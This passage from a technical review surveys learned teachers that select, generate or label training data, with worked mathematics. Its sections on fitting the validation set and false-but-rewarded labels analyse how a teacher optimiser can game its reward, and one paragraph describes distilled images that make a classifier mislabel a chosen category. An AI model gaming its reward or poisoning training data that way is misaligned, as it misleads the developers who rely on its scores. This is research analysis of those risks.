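The reward arrives at the end of the student's training. The researchers fix an accuracy threshold $\tau$ and a maximum number of batches $T'$ in advance. If the student's accuracy on a held-out set first passes $\tau$ at batch $i_\tau$, the teacher receives

$$r_T = -\log\left(\frac{i_\tau}{T'}\right).$$

With $T' = 10{,}000$, a teacher gets a reward of 0.92 if its student passes the threshold at batch 4,000, and 1.20 if the student passes it at batch 3,000. The reward does not depend on anything after that point, so a teacher whose student stalls just above the threshold gets the same reward as one whose student passes it at the same batch and keeps improving.

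The update is REINFORCE, the plainest form of policy gradient. With $s_t$ for the numbers the teacher sees at step $t$ and $a_t$ for its decision, the update follows

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log \pi_\phi(a_t \mid s_t)\,(r_T - b),$$

where $b$ is a moving average of the rewards from earlier students. Every decision in the run gets the same credit, whether it kept a useful example or a useless one.

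Fan and colleagues trained the teacher on half of each training set and used 5% of that half to compute the reward. They then froze the teacher, had it teach a new student on the other half, and measured that student on a separate test set. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the taught student reached 96% accuracy with roughly 45% of the examples an untaught student needed. The share was about 50% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and about 75% on IMDB, a set of film reviews that the student sorts into positive and negative. The teacher also beat a control that dropped the same share of examples in each pass through the data but picked them at random, so the choice of examples mattered as well as the number.

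The reward did not refer to difficulty, but the teacher learned to select examples by difficulty, and its selections varied with the student. For the image classifiers, it dropped more examples as training went on, mostly easy ones. For the review classifier, it started with easy examples and let in harder ones later. When Fan and colleagues removed the inputs that describe the student, the advantage over ordinary training disappeared, while removing the example's label did little harm. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the reward revealed an incentive to adapt to the student, and the teacher learned to adapt.

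The trained teacher also worked on students it had never taught. A teacher trained with a simple network on handwritten digits sped up the training of a 32-layer image network on CIFAR-10, and the reverse transfer worked too. The teacher had evidently learned something about how such networks train, since details of particular digits would not help with photographs.

The gains depended closely on what the reward measured. In one IMDB experiment, Fan and colleagues changed the reward from speed to held-out accuracy after 15 passes through the data. The student then reached 89.46% on the test set, against 88.54% without a teacher and 88.80% with a fixed easy-to-hard rule. By contrast, *Learning to Reweight with Deep Interactions* (Fan, Xia and colleagues, 2020) reports that the original data-selection teacher, designed for speed, barely changed final error rates on two photograph datasets.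 It also describes the reinforcement-learned teacher as relatively hard to optimise, and replaces it with one trained by meta-gradients.

### A policy that sets a simulator

Ruiz and colleagues let the teacher create new data instead of choosing among existing examples. Their main simulator draws street scenes, and its settings include how often cars appear, the mix of car types, the length of the road and the weather, about twenty numbers in all. The teacher is a bell-curve distribution over these settings with a fixed spread, and training moves only its centre. Each round of training works as follows:

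1. The policy samples several sets of simulator settings.
2. The simulator generates a labelled dataset from each set.
3. A separate student trains on each dataset.
4. Each student's accuracy on a validation set, minus the baseline, becomes the reward for its settings.
5. REINFORCE moves the centre of the distribution towards settings with above-average rewards.

The main test on real photographs used KITTI, a collection of street scenes recorded from a moving car. The student marked which pixels belong to cars, and its score was the area where its marking overlapped the true one, divided by the total area covered by either. After 600 iterations, a student trained on data from the learned settings scored 0.579 on unseen photographs, compared with 0.480 for random settings and 0.407 for a random search over settings. A student trained on 982 real annotated photographs scored 0.778, so the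 learned settings closed only part of the gap between random settings and real data. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the scores have no error bars and the random search, oddly, did worse than random settings.

Ruiz and colleagues did not measure how closely their simulated streets resembled KITTI, but they used a smaller experiment to test whether training data must be realistic. The student had to separate two classes of points on a plane, each spread over three clusters. The simulator had only two clusters per class, so it could not copy the true data. The learned data were "clearly different" from the test data, but the student trained on them classified 99.6% of test points correctly, compared with 99.5% for a student trained on data from the true distribution.

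The simulator's limits forced that mismatch, so it doesn't show that a teacher would choose unrealistic data. Ruiz and colleagues came closer to showing this when they generated the validation scenes with the same simulator. Students trained on the learned settings scored higher than the best of several students trained on the settings that had produced those scenes. The reward depends only on the student's accuracy, so it doesn't favor realistic data if other data train better students.

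Ruiz and colleagues also kept one extra student throughout the policy's training and trained it further on each new batch of simulated data. It did better than a student trained only on data from the final settings, which they attribute to the greater variety of its data. The policy's reward came from students that each saw a single dataset, so it could not reflect the benefit of variety across datasets.

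### The student's training as the teacher's environment

*Reinforcement Teaching* (Lewandowski, Muslimani and colleagues, 2022) puts such designs into a common framework. It treats the teacher as a reinforcement learning agent, which acts in an environment and collects rewards as the environment changes state. The environment is the student's learning process. Its state is the student's parameters, and the student's own training algorithm determines how that state changes. The teacher acts by changing something the student cannot, such as where in a maze the student starts practising or how large its training steps are. An episode starts with an untrained student and ends when the student reaches a target score or runs out of time.

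This gives the teacher a long time horizon. Suppose drills raise a student's score by 5 points a session but never past 70, while groundwork adds nothing for four sessions and 20 points in each session after that. If the target is 80 and the teacher's reward is −1 for every session before the student reaches it, groundwork reaches the target in eight sessions and drills never do. A teacher that judged each session by its immediate effect would choose drills, but one trained on the total reward over the episode can learn to choose groundwork. In the experiments on training steps, the teacher also discounted rewards by 1% for each step of delay, so a reward 200 steps away counted for about 13% of its value.

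A cost of 1 per session tells the teacher little about which sessions helped. Lewandowski and colleagues therefore added the change in the student's score, which they call learning progress. If $m(\theta_t)$ is the student's score at step $t$, then without discounting the added rewards sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left[m(\theta_{t+1}) - m(\theta_t)\right] = m(\theta_T) - m(\theta_0).$$

Changes in the student's score between the start and end of training cancel out. A teacher that lets its student fall from 50 to 40 and then brings it back to 50 gets no net reward, whereas a reward that counted only improvements would give it 10 points for the recovery.

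Small changes to such a reward can matter a great deal. For students whose scores have no fixed scale, Lewandowski and colleagues outline an alternative that adds 1 when the score rises and subtracts 1 when it falls. With the penalty of 1 per step, every improving step then has a net reward of 0. A teacher that reaches the target in a hundred tiny improvements scores as well as one that gets there in five, so the penalty no longer favors faster teaching.

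In one of their tests, the student learns to cross a small grid of rooms, and in another it learns to move a robot arm to a target. The table gives the area under the student's learning curve, which is larger when the student learns faster or ends up performing better. The teacher had the same information about the student in every row.

| Teacher's reward | Grid of rooms | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
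| Cost per step plus learning progress | 26.5 | 34.6 |
| Cost per step only | 20.3 | 16.5 |
| Learning to Teach reward | 23.6 | 14.2 |

The averages are over ten runs. The difference between 26.5 and 23.6 on the grid could be due to chance, but the other differences are statistically significant. Transfer was less reliable than in Learning to Teach. A teacher trained on artificial problems to set the step size helped new students on two simple image datasets, but did worse than the best constant step size on CIFAR-10.

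Each teacher episode requires training one student to completion. The teachers in the maze, grid and robot-arm tasks trained for 300, 90 and 50 episodes respectively, which was practical because the students were small.

### One reward for 10,000 examples

The cost of a student matters more when a single reward has to cover many choices. Suppose a teacher builds a training set from 10,000 candidate examples, includes each with probability one half, and has a separate logit for each. Let $a_i$ be 1 if example $i$ is in the set and 0 if not. Including it changes the student's final score $R$ by $c_i$, which is $+c$ for helpful examples and $-c$ for harmful ones, and the effects add up. If the baseline $b$ is the average score, one student run updates the logit for example $i$ by

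$$(R-b)\left(a_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) = \frac{c_i}{4} + \left(a_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\sum_{j \neq i} c_j\left(a_j - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

The signal from example $i$ is $c_i/4$. The sum over the other 9,999 examples averages zero, but its contribution to a single update has a standard deviation of about $25c$, a hundred times larger than the signal. Averaging over $N$ runs shrinks this noise by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$, so it takes about 10,000 trained students to bring the noise down to the size of the signal. If each student takes an hour to train, that is more than a year on one machine. Random variation in the student's own training would add noise and increase the number of students needed.

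Learning to Teach and Learning to Simulate avoided this by giving the teacher very few parameters. Suppose all 10,000 examples are of one kind, each changes the score by the same $c$, and the teacher has a single logit for keeping that kind. The update is then $cX^2$, where $X = \sum_i (a_i - \tfrac{1}{2})$. Its average is $2{,}500c$ and its standard deviation is about $3{,}500c$, so averaging two runs brings the noise down to the size of the signal. This fits Fan and colleagues' report that their digit teacher was ready after 50 students. However, such a teacher can only learn about the kinds of example that its parameters distinguish, such as hard ones or rainy streets.

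In *AutoSimulate*, Behl, Baydin and colleagues (2020) criticised Learning to Simulate for needing several complete rounds of rendering, training and validation for each update to the simulator's settings. They instead estimated how the trained student would change if the settings changed slightly, which takes only one student run per update. They report finding good settings up to 50 times faster, with up to 30 times less generated data. Their formula weights each rendered image by an estimate of how training on it would affect the validation loss, so a single run gives separate credit to every image. The estimate assumes that small changes in the settings shift the student's best parameters only slightly.

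The problem is worse for teachers that write text, because they have far more parameters and choices. Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* that giving one reward per dataset could take thousands of times more computation than ordinary reinforcement learning of a language model. When they used one reward per dataset to train a generator to produce a particular 32-character code, it never learned any part of the code, whereas rewarding each text separately succeeded. Other recent methods also score items individually. *Optimsyn* (2026) rewards a policy for the estimated training value of each question and answer. *Ask to Distill* (2026) scores each question using a frozen student and a frozen teacher, without training a student on it, so its score is a proxy reward.

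### What a teacher gains by fitting the validation set

The objective in Learning to Simulate is the student's loss on one validation set. Developers want a student that does well on the task, but the teacher is rewarded for any gain on that set, even one that doesn't carry over to new data. If annotators had labelled vans as cars in a validation set, a teacher that could choose labels would get a higher reward by teaching its student the same mistake.

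A small validation set also makes the reward noisy. If Fan and colleagues held out the usual 5% in their IMDB accuracy experiment, the reward came from 625 reviews. At 88.5% accuracy, the standard error on 625 reviews is about 1.3 points, larger than the 0.92 points that the teacher gained over no teaching. Among 50 equally good students with independent errors, the luckiest would score nearly 3 points above its true accuracy. Real students share many mistakes, which makes the effect smaller, but a teacher can still drift towards choices that happen to suit those reviews.

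Fan and colleagues guarded against this by testing on separate data, and the IMDB gain held up on 25,000 test reviews. Ruiz and colleagues also tested on unseen photographs. Both teachers had little means of cheating anyway, because Fan's could only keep or drop correctly labelled examples using a few hundred parameters, and Ruiz's could only adjust about twenty settings.

The reward also limits how much a teacher can learn about the validation set. A score on 1,000 questions takes one of 1,001 values, so each student run gives the teacher less than 10 bits. Learning the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions takes 1,000 bits, which means at least 100 runs, and far more in practice because each score combines all the answers. A teacher that writes its own text could still eventually put the validation answers into its lessons. This would raise the student's score just as better teaching would,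 and only a test on questions outside the validation set could distinguish the two.

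## Generative Teaching Networks: synthetic data shaped by differentiating through training

Differentiating through a student's training gives far more information per run than the single score that a policy gradient uses. For a hundred colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, one backward pass through the student's training gives a derivative for each of the 307,200 pixel values. *Generative Teaching Networks* (Such, Rawal and colleagues, 2019), from Uber's AI laboratory, used gradients of this kind to train a generator, a network that produces images solely for training other networks.

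Each round of the generator's training has five steps:

1. The generator turns lists of numbers, each paired with a label such as "7", into images.
2. A new student trains on the images for a fixed number of steps, 32 for handwritten digits and 128 for photographs. Its weights are random, and so is its architecture, meaning the number and size of its parts.
3. The student classifies real images, and its loss on them becomes the generator's loss.
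4. The gradient of that loss flows back through every student step and updates the generator, along with the student's step size and momentum (how much of each step carries over into the next).
5. The researchers discard the student.

Unlike the teacher in Learning to Teach, which adapted to its student's progress, this generator receives no information about the individual student. In its best version, it gives every student the same 32 batches of 128 images in the same order. Such and colleagues produced this fixed sequence by training the input numbers along with the generator, and students learned better from it than from the same number of images in shuffled order. They also tried having the generator produce the labels, as probabilities over the ten digits, but those students did worse.

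### The chain rule over two student steps

Two student steps are enough to show how the gradient gets back to the generator. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the two batches of images, both of which depend on the generator's parameters $\phi$. Let $\ell$ be the student's training loss and $L$ its loss on real data. Leaving out momentum, the student's parameters change as follows:

$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \eta \nabla_\theta \ell(x_1, \theta_0), \qquad \theta_2 = \theta_1 - \eta \nabla_\theta \ell(x_2, \theta_1).$$

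Write $M_t$ for the rate at which the student's gradient at step $t$ changes with $\phi$ when the student's parameters stay fixed. Write $H_2$ for the Hessian of the loss at the second step, the matrix of second derivatives that gives the change in the gradient when the student's parameters move. The generator affects $\theta_1$ only through the first batch, so $d\theta_1/d\phi = -\eta M_1$. It affects $\theta_2$ through the second batch and also through $\theta_1$:

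$$\frac{d\theta_2}{d\phi} = (I - \eta H_2)\frac{d\theta_1}{d\phi} - \eta M_2.$$

Substituting gives the generator's gradient:

$$\frac{dL}{d\phi} = -\eta\, \nabla L(\theta_2)^\top \left[M_2 + (I - \eta H_2)\, M_1\right].$$

The factor $I - \eta H_2$ measures how much of the first lesson's effect remains after the second lesson. Suppose the student has one weight, the step size is 0.5, and each lesson has curvature 1, so each lesson moves the weight halfway to its target. Raising the second target by 1 raises the final weight by 0.5. Raising the first target by 1 raises it by only 0.25, because the second step undoes half of the change.

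With more steps, each lesson's term is multiplied by one such factor for every step that follows it. If the factor is 0.9, the term for the first of 128 lessons shrinks to about a millionth of its original size. Neural networks also have directions of negative curvature, in which the factor exceeds 1. At 1.1, the first lesson's term grows 21-fold over 32 steps and about 200,000-fold over 128. Feng, Vedantam and Kempe (2023), in *Embarassingly Simple Dataset Distillation*, blame these products for the unstable gradients they measured when they differentiated through 120 student steps.

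Such and colleagues found that their training quickly diverged unless they chose its settings well, and adding student steps made this worse. Weight normalisation helped most. It stores each set of weights as a direction and a length, and updates the two independently. In 20 runs with different settings, it made the final loss much less sensitive to them.

The backward pass also needs the student's state at every step, whereas ordinary training needs only the current one. Such and colleagues stored the student's weights after each step and recomputed everything else during the backward pass. The extra computation made each gradient about 2.5 times slower than an ordinary one. A student with 10 million parameters takes about 40 megabytes per step at four bytes each, or 5 gigabytes for 128 steps, which fits on one graphics processor. A language model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each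 would need about 2 terabytes for 128 steps.

### Digits, photographs and a search for better networks

The digit experiment compared three sources of training data for a new student taking 32 steps: generated images, real MNIST images, and synthetic images whose pixels the researchers had optimised directly, without a generator. Over five runs each, students trained on generated images did significantly better than both other groups. Clune, Rawal and colleagues (2019), in a company article also titled *Generative Teaching Networks*, reported 98.9% accuracy for the students trained on generated images. Each student trained for about half a second on 4,096 images, fewer than a tenth of the number in MNIST, and used each image once. Such and colleagues reported that students in Learning to Teach needed about 300 times as many steps to pass 98%, though the networks differed.

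The generator's loss was computed on 50,000 real digits. A teacher trained by meta-gradient could fit these much faster than one trained by policy gradient. The 98.9% accuracy is a fair measure because it comes from a separate test set of 10,000 digits.

Students trained on synthetic data improved with more steps or larger batches than those used to train the generator, so the generator had not merely fitted one training schedule. But given enough steps, students trained on real data overtook them.

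On CIFAR-10, Clune and colleagues report that students trained on the generator's images reached a given accuracy four times faster than students trained on real photographs. The published curves measure accuracy on the same photographs used to compute the generator's loss, so they are weaker evidence of accuracy on new photographs.

Such and colleagues wanted fast learning to speed up the search for better network architectures, which usually requires training hundreds of candidates for hours each. They sampled 800 designs at random, trained each for 128 steps on generated images, and ranked them by accuracy. The generator had trained only with small, simple networks and none of the candidates. For the top half of this ranking, the rank correlation with the results of much longer training on real data was 0.56 (1 would mean the same order). Training on real images took about 1,200 steps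 to match that correlation. Across all 800 designs, the correlation was only 0.36.

They then trained the winning design fully on real data, and did the same for the winner of a search that had used real data throughout:

| Data used to rank designs | Search time on one processor | Final error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Generated images | 16 hours | 3.84% |
| Real images | 10 days | 3.88% |

Training the generator took half of the 16 hours. The difference in error is four test images in 10,000, and each search ran only once, so the gain is in time rather than accuracy.

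### Lessons that do not look like the subject

Most of the generated digits and all of the generated photographs are unrecognisable to a person. In the digit sequence, recognisable images appear only in the last two batches. By then, students had already passed 98% accuracy on handwritten digits by training on the unrecognisable images.

The generator's loss, like the reward in Learning to Simulate, contains no term for resemblance to real data. Clune and colleagues compare the generated images to basketball drills, such as dribbling two balls at once, which improve players without looking like a game. When Such and colleagues added a second loss that rewarded realism, the generator produced ordinary-looking digits.

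Such and colleagues do not claim to know why the images look strange. Realistic images might teach better, but the optimiser may fail to find them. The recognisable digits appear at the end of the sequence, where the gradient passes through the fewest student steps, which fits this explanation. Strange images might instead teach better, perhaps because a single image can hold many versions of a 7. Or realism may make no difference, and the effective images are mostly strange because strange images far outnumber realistic ones. All three explanations can account for the fact that averaging all the generated images of a digit gives a recognisable digit. The CIFAR-10 sequence did not become more realistic at the end, which counts somewhat against the first explanation.

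Whichever is right, a person who inspected these lessons could not have judged what a student would learn from them. This matters because changing only the loss at the end of the chain can produce lessons that harm a student. In *Dataset Distillation*, Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2018) used the same kind of gradient to make images that, after one training step, caused a well-trained classifier to mistake one category for another chosen in advance while still classifying the rest accurately. They optimised the images on 2,000 classifiers and tested them on 200 others, so the attack did not need the target classifier's exact weights.

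### Images fitted to one starting point

Wang and colleagues optimized the pixels of the training images directly by gradient descent, along with the student's step size, instead of training a generator. When the student's initial weights were known, training on ten images (one per digit) raised its MNIST accuracy from 12.9% to 93.8%. Training on a hundred images raised a CIFAR-10 student's accuracy from 8.8% to 54.0%. The same networks reached about 99% and 80% with full training on real data.

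These images look like noise. *Soft-Label Dataset Distillation and Text Dataset Distillation* (2019) explains that they contain information about the student's initial weights as well as the dataset, and that a student with different initial weights doesn't reach high accuracy when trained on them.

A student with two weights shows how a training example comes to depend on the student's starting point. The student predicts by multiplying each input by its weight and adding the results. Its weights start at $(0,0)$, and the ideal weights are $(3,4)$. One example, with input $(3,4)$ and target 10, can teach it the ideal weights in one update with a step size of 0.1. The student predicts 0, so its error is $-10$, and the update adds $0.1 \times 10 \times (3,4)$ to the weights, which brings them to exactly $(3,4)$.

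The example works because its input points from this student's weights to the ideal ones. A student that starts at $(0,5)$ predicts 20 for the same input, and its update moves it to $(-3,1)$, more than twice as far from the ideal weights as before. Wang and colleagues prove that for such linear students, one step can reach the best weights from every starting point only if there are at least as many examples as weights. That means two examples here, but could mean hundreds of thousands for image classifiers.

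They therefore also optimised images for students with random initial weights, averaging the loss over several students at each update. The images then began to look like the things they depicted, and accuracy fell:

| 100 training images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised for one known start | 96.6% | 54.0% |
| Optimised for random starts | 79.5% | 36.8% |
| Real images chosen at random | 68.6% | 21.3% |

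The 17-point drop between the first two rows on each dataset is the gain that came from fitting the images to one set of weights. Randomising the students removed that gain, but the teacher could still exploit anything the sampled students had in common, such as their architecture.

### Changing the student's architecture

*Improved Distribution Matching for Dataset Condensation* (2023) tested this kind of fit with images made by a method that needs less compute, which matches the statistics of synthetic and real images inside a network. The researchers made 100 CIFAR-10 images with one architecture and used them to train students with four architectures: ConvNet, a small network common in this field, and three larger standard designs.

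| Images made with | ConvNet student | AlexNet student | VGG student | ResNet student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 53.0% | 44.6% | 47.8% | 44.6% |
| AlexNet | 44.8% | 41.4% | 43.1% | 41.0% |
| VGG | 41.2% | 37.4% | 41.7% | 38.8% |
| ResNet | 38.3% | 37.0% | 39.0% | 39.0% |

The fall from 53.0% to 44.6% in the top row probably overstates how closely the images are fitted to ConvNet. Every other student learned more from ConvNet's images than from images made with its own architecture, so the larger networks seem to learn less from any 100 images.

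Feng and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories, using one image per category. On images that an earlier method had optimised for wide networks, wide students scored 39.3% and narrow ones 35.5%, a lead of 3.8 points for the wide students. On Feng and colleagues' own images, optimised for narrow networks, wide students scored 36.5% and narrow ones 35.3%, a lead of 1.2 points. If wide networks were merely better students, the two leads would be about equal. The difference suggests that the images are modestly fitted to the width they were optimised for, although the methods also differ in other ways.

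Distilled images also depend on each other, because optimising them jointly spreads the useful information across the set. Feng and colleagues found that students trained on five images per category, drawn at random from a distilled set of fifty, did worse than students trained on the same number of random real photographs.

*DIVER* (2026) still described weak transfer between architectures as a critical limitation of existing methods. Such and colleagues had reduced the dependence on architecture by sampling a new one for every student, and their architecture search results suggest that this worked well enough to rank unfamiliar designs.

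### Longer student runs and larger models

Other methods overtook the direct approach for some years. *Dataset Distillation by Matching Training Trajectories* (2022) drops the student's final loss from the objective. It records the weights of networks as they train on real data, then adjusts the synthetic images until a student trained on them has similar weights throughout its training. Matching weights is a proxy for the student's performance, on the assumption that a student with similar weights will score similarly.

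Differentiating through training later caught up. *A Comprehensive Survey of Dataset Distillation* (2023) credits the recovery to work by Deng and Russakovsky, who added momentum to the student's training and extended it to 200 steps. Feng and colleagues then cut the cost by differentiating through only a part of each run. In one set-up they let a student train for up to 120 steps, stopped it at a random point, measured its loss there, and sent the gradient back through only the last 40 steps. Li, Gou and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Random*, chose the window's position and length according to how strongly the student was changing. They also replaced the Hessians with cheaper approximations to save time and memory, and their full method ran 3.9 times faster than Feng and colleagues' and used 63% less memory. The figures below are for 100 synthetic images on CIFAR-10:

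| Method | Student accuracy |
|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, random starts (2018) | 36.8% |
| Deng and Russakovsky (2022) | 62.4% |
| Feng and colleagues (2023) | 69.4% |
| Li, Gou and colleagues (2025) | 72.4% |
| Same small network, all 50,000 real images | 84.8% |

The 2018 result used a different network, so it isn't strictly comparable. In Li, Gou and colleagues' comparison, the best method that does not differentiate through training reached 71.8%, so the direct approach now leads only slightly.

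A window limits which of a lesson's effects the teacher's gradient includes. In the two-step formula, a window covering only the second step deletes the term $(I - \eta H_2) M_1$, which has the same effect as a stop-gradient on $\theta_1$. The first lesson still changes the student, but the teacher's gradient no longer accounts for that change. *Dataset Distillation using Neural Feature Regression* (2022) warns that such truncation can bias the gradient badly. Feng and colleagues confirmed that a window fixed at the end of the run did worse than differentiating through the whole run. Moving the window at random gives every part of the run some credit, but a lesson gets no credit for effects more than 40 steps later. Meta Pseudo Labels, a 2020 method, uses the shortest possible window, a single step.

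Longer windows have not made distilled images a full substitute for real ones. *What is Dataset Distillation Learning?* (2024) found that students trained on distilled images make predictions similar to those of networks trained on real data and stopped early. For images made by differentiating through training, the closest match in accuracy was a network stopped after 130 steps. Feng and colleagues also found that adding more distilled images did little to improve results on the hardest test examples. Distilled images seem to contain mainly what a network would learn first from real data, which may be why real data produce better students when training runs longer.

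The same limit appears on ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Li, Gou and colleagues reached 30.6% accuracy with ten images per category, but their small network reaches only 33.8% when trained on the full dataset. *Accelerating Large-Scale Dataset Distillation via Exploration-Exploitation Optimization* (2026) reports 50% with ten images per category and 58.9% with fifty, so it must have used a stronger student. *Beyond Dataset Distillation* (2026) reports matching the accuracy of the full dataset only with at least 700 images per category, or about half the original dataset. Sets of that size also worked for several architectures other than the one used to prepare them.

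For larger models, researchers have used gradients through training to choose among real examples instead of generating new ones. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) gives each training example a weight and computes how the final loss would change if the example counted slightly more. It then adds copies of the helpful examples, removes harmful ones, and repeats. The weights are continuous even when the examples are text, so this method avoids the problem that discrete text poses for a generator. Thrush and colleagues get around that problem by combining such gradients with a policy gradient.

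*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) extends the approach to bigger models by differentiating through segments of training instead of the whole run. It also uses one student's results to train a function that assigns the weights. Unlike a table of weights, which covers only the examples in it, the function lets developers weight later data that no student has seen, without repeating the optimisation.

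## Meta Pseudo Labels: a teacher corrected after each student step

Labelled images are expensive and unlabelled ones are nearly free, so developers often have a teacher label the unlabelled images for a student. An older recipe called Pseudo Labels trains the teacher on whatever labelled images exist, freezes it, and trains the student on its guesses, mistakes included. Pham, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Meta Pseudo Labels*, kept the teacher learning alongside the student. Each step of their method has three parts:

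1. The teacher samples a label for each image in an unlabelled batch, according to its own probabilities.
2. The student takes one training step on those labels.
3. The student classifies a batch of labelled images, and the effect of its step on that loss determines how the teacher changes.

The student doesn't train on labelled images during this phase, so they can be used to test it repeatedly as it learns. The teacher and student have the same architecture but separate weights, and a single student is trained throughout.

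### From a student step to a single number

Take one unlabelled image. Let $\pi_\phi(y)$ be the teacher's probability for label $y$, and let $g(y)$ be the gradient of the student's loss, $-\log p_\theta(y)$, when it trains on that label. Averaged over the labels the teacher might sample, one step of size $\eta$ takes the student to

$$\bar\theta' = \theta - \eta \sum_y \pi_\phi(y)\, g(y).$$

Let $L$ be the student's loss on the labelled images. If $\theta$ is a constant, the teacher's parameters appear only in $\pi_\phi(y)$. The chain rule and the logarithm identity behind the policy gradient then give

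$$\nabla_\phi L(\bar\theta') = -\eta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\phi}\left[\nabla L(\bar\theta')^\top g(y)\; \nabla \log \pi_\phi(y)\right].$$

The method estimates this from one sampled label $\hat y$ and the student's actual new parameters $\theta'$. To lower the loss, the teacher moves along

$$h\, \nabla \log \pi_\phi(\hat y), \qquad h = \eta\, \nabla L(\theta')^\top g(\hat y).$$

The feedback $h$ is a single number. The student's step was $-\eta\, g(\hat y)$, so to first order $h$ equals $L(\theta) - L(\theta')$, the amount by which the step lowered the student's loss on the labelled images. The derivation turns a meta-gradient into a policy gradient whose reward is the student's improvement over one step.

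For example, suppose the student has one logit for "cat", currently 0, which it uses for every image. The labelled image is a cat and the step size is 0.1. If the teacher samples "cat" for the unlabelled image, the student's logit rises to 0.05 and $h$ is $+0.0244$, close to the actual fall in loss of 0.0247. If the teacher samples "dog", the logit falls to $-0.05$ and $h$ is $-0.0256$. If the teacher's own logit is also 0, sampling "cat" raises it by 0.0122 and sampling "dog" raises it by 0.0128 (before multiplying by the teacher's step size), so both updates favour "cat". In the two-lesson example, a raw score without a baseline gave one of the draws the wrong sign. An improvement needs a baseline less because it is already relative to the student's earlier performance.

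All the labels in a batch share one $h$. The largest experiment used batches of 16,384 unlabelled images, which makes the credit for any one label very noisy. But the teacher in that run got feedback at each of a million steps, whereas Learning to Teach got one reward from each finished student.

In practice, Pham and colleagues replaced the dot product in $h$ with the cosine similarity of the two gradients, because the dot product ranged from about $-50{,}000$ to $50{,}000$. They call this change crucial for stability. Cosine similarity preserves the sign of the feedback but discards the size of the student's improvement.

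### What the one-step approximation drops

Meta Pseudo Labels aims to minimise the loss of a student that has finished training on the teacher's labels. Computing the gradient of that loss would mean differentiating through the whole training run, as Generative Teaching Networks do for short runs. Meta Pseudo Labels instead uses only the latest step and treats the student's parameters before it as fixed, although they depend on the teacher's earlier labels.

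Each label therefore gets credit once, for its immediate effect on the student, and none for later effects. In the earlier example of drills and groundwork, such a teacher would choose drills. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, an incentive to prepare the student for later lessons exists but is hidden from this gradient.

### Labels that pay without being true

Rewarding the teacher after each student step can also favour false labels. Suppose the student predicts a single number $w$, currently 0, and the true value is 1. The student trains with a step size of 0.1 on the loss $\frac{1}{2}(w - t)^2$, where $t$ is the teacher's label, so one step moves $w$ to $0.1t$. The true label, $t = 1$, moves $w$ to 0.1, where the loss against the true value is 0.405, while the false label $t = 10$ moves $w$ to 1, where that loss is 0.

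A small step covers only a tenth of the distance to the label, so a teacher scored after that step does best by placing the label ten times too far away. With more steps before the test, the best constant label gets closer to the truth. After $k$ steps on the same label the student is at $t(1 - 0.9^k)$, so the best label is $1/(1 - 0.9^k)$:

| Student steps before the test | Best label when the truth is 1 |
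|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 |
| 2 | 5.26 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 40 | 1.02 |

A teacher that keeps receiving feedback corrects itself. If the label starts at 1 and the teacher adjusts it after every student step by gradient descent with a step size of 1, the label climbs to 1.50 by step 12. The student's prediction passes the true value of 1 at step 13 and overshoots to 1.28, and then both the label and the prediction settle at 1. But a new student trained to convergence on the label frozen at step 12 would predict 1.5.

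Class probabilities limit this exaggeration because they lie between 0 and 1. The most extreme label for a cat is 100% cat, which is also the true label if the image is certainly a cat. Exaggeration misleads when the right answer is uncertain. Suppose 70% of images like this one are cats, and the student's logit is 0, so it predicts 50%. To predict 70%, its logit must reach about 0.85. With a step size of 0.1, getting there in one step would take a label of about 9, so the teacher does best by labeling the image 100% cat. Once the student's estimate passes 70%, the feedback changes sign and the teacher's confidence falls.

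The ceiling does not stop a teacher from giving the wrong class. Suppose the student's logit for "cat" is one weight times a feature of the image, and the weight starts at 0. The labelled image is a typical cat with feature 1, and the unlabelled image is an odd-looking cat with feature $-0.5$. Training on the correct label for the odd cat lowers the weight by 0.025 and makes the student worse on the typical cat, while training on "not a cat" raises the weight by 0.025 and makes the student better. The feedback therefore trains the teacher to mislabel the odd cat. A student with more weights could get both cats right, and an exam that included odd cats would penalise the error, so the risk is greatest with small students and small exams.

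Pham and colleagues also trained the teacher on two other losses, which tie its labels more directly to the truth. One is ordinary supervised training on the labelled images, and the other is Unsupervised Data Augmentation (UDA), which trains the teacher to give the same answer for an image and a distorted copy of it. They added these losses because they improved results, and report that the feedback also works well without them. With both, a teacher that drifted towards false but helpful labels would have a higher loss on the labelled images.

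Labels that aren't probabilities need an upper limit set separately. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Teacher For Face Anti-Spoofing*, trained a student to tell live faces from printed photos, screens and masks. Their student learns by squared error to match a map of numbers, so its loss sets no bound on the label, as in the example with $w$. They fixed the map for every live face at zero, so the teacher can never label a live face as fake. They confined the map for fake faces to values between 0 and 2, which is at most twice the common handmade label of 1. They also used a second teacher network to set the targets on the validation images, because they argued that evaluating a teacher against its own targets would misjudge it. Such a teacher could raise its score by choosing targets that are easier to match.

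### Two moons and ImageNet

Pham and colleagues first tested the feedback on 2,000 points that form two crescents on a plane, with three labelled points in each. A classifier trained only on the six labelled points got them all right but did not separate the crescents. A student trained on that classifier's frozen labels misclassified half the data, including some of the labelled points. With feedback, the errors on labelled points would have counted against the teacher, and in the example shown, Meta Pseudo Labels separated the crescents. Pham and colleagues report a "much higher success rate" over a few random datasets but give no rates, so the experiment illustrates the mechanism but does not measure how much it helps.

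The large experiment used all of ImageNet's labelled training images and 130 million images from JFT, a private Google collection, without their labels. The teacher and student each had 480 million parameters. Training took 11 days on 2,048 of Google's TPU cores, and afterwards the student trained briefly on the labelled images. The student then classified 90.2% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, compared with a previous record of 88.6%. Later models have reached about 91%.

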